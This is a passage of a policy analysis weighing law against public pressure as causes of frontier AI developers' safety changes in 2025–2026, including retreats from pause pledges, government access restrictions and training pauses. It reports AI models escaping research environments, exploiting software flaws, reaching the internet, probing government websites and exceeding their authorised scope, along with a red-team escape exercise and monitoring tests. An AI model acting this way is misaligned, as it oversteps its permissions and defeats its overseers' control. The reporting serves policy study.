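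Competition is a likelier cause of the change than SB 53, since the new condition refers directly to competitors. In April 2025, before California passed SB 53, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. SB 53 does give developers a reason to avoid precise promises, and the change came eight weeks after the law made published frameworks enforceable. But Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate document two months before the change, so it is unclear whether California could ever have enforced the old pledge.

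According to the 2026 index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges. All four companies had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. That promise was not legally binding, and nobody could penalise them for retreating from it. The reviewers said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

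A unilateral pause might achieve little if less careful developers took the lead, so the retreat may be reasonable. But it shows that developers can back away from a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome.

### Two government interventions in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. The ban included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

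The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the government was worried about a possible way around safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users whom the government had approved (Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*). Officials wanted to approve access to the model, GPT-5.6, customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

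The cause is unusually clear in both cases, but neither intervention used a law written for frontier AI safety. The Commerce Department relied on export controls. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of them unprecedented and legally questionable. The interventions temporarily changed who could use the models, but there is no public evidence that they changed how either company tests or secures its models.

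The government did not publish its order to Anthropic, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely on the company's description of it. An authority could therefore make a request that the public never hears about, so it is harder to be sure why developers paused later that year.

### The pauses from July to September

OpenAI first halted some training in July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. It later said it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

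OpenAI announced a second training pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It paused because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates that incident to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that training resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause began around 20 September. NDTV's date may be a misprint.

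During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software, restricted its networks and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. These changes in practice took time away from training. This account comes mostly from OpenAI, although METR and Redwood Research separately tested part of its monitoring.

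In September OpenAI also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

No authority is publicly known to have ordered or requested any of these steps. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the September pause as OpenAI's own decision. President Trump said at about the same time that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A private request is possible, though one from the White House would have contradicted his public position.

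OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful. California's Attorney General was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers in August. Continuing to train models that were known to escape would have looked bad in court.

OpenAI also faced pressure from the public and from staff in the industry. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May but is not known to have paused any training until July, when the attack was public. That suggests its internal knowledge was not enough to make it stop. But the attack was also much more serious than anything OpenAI is known to have seen in May, so publicity may not have been the deciding factor.

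The table rates how strongly the public evidence supports the likeliest cause of each change.

| Date | Company | Change | Likeliest cause | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | xAI | Publishes its overdue framework and a report on Grok 4 | EU duties, with help from public criticism | Moderate |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds manipulation to its framework | EU Code | Weak to moderate |
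| December 2025 | Anthropic | Publishes a compliance framework | SB 53 | Strong for the document, weak for any new practice |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause | Competition | Moderate |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department order | Strong |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Limits access to GPT-5.6 | White House request | Strong |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some training | Hugging Face attack and the reaction to it | Strong for the attack, weak for the role of law |
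| September 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses again and bars internet access during frontier training | Further escapes by its own models | Strong for the escapes, weak for the role of law |

### Public pressure or law

The last two rows could support the view that voluntary action did more than law. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, invited outside reviewers and stopped training, although SB 53 required none of this. The clearest products of the new laws, meanwhile, were documents. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that even the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He cited the fact that more than half of the companies now answer it, but this is weak evidence, especially since xAI had just stopped answering.

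Public pressure did not stop four companies from weakening their pledges to pause. It seems to work best just after a dramatic incident, and the known pauses lasted only days or weeks.

The opposing view is that the prospect of law, together with duties to disclose, made this pressure possible. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so even these voluntary promises were made with regulation in prospect. SB 53 then required large developers to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project could not have accused OpenAI of breaking its framework if the framework had not been published.

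This mechanism is plausible but has produced few results so far. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex led to an argument about wording and no known change to the model's safeguards. OpenAI did change its practice in July, but the pressure began with Hugging Face's own announcement, not a legally required report. The law may still have affected how OpenAI responded, since an investigation is more threatening when the state can compare a company's conduct with its published promises.

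Voluntary action better explains the changes developers made to training in 2026, while legal duties explain most of their new documents. A duty that gets little public attention would help distinguish the two explanations better than another scandal would. For example, the EU Code requires a register of stored model copies, which hardly anyone campaigns for. If several developers set up their registers just after signing the Code, public pressure would be an unlikely explanation. The AI Office could ask each developer when it set up its register.
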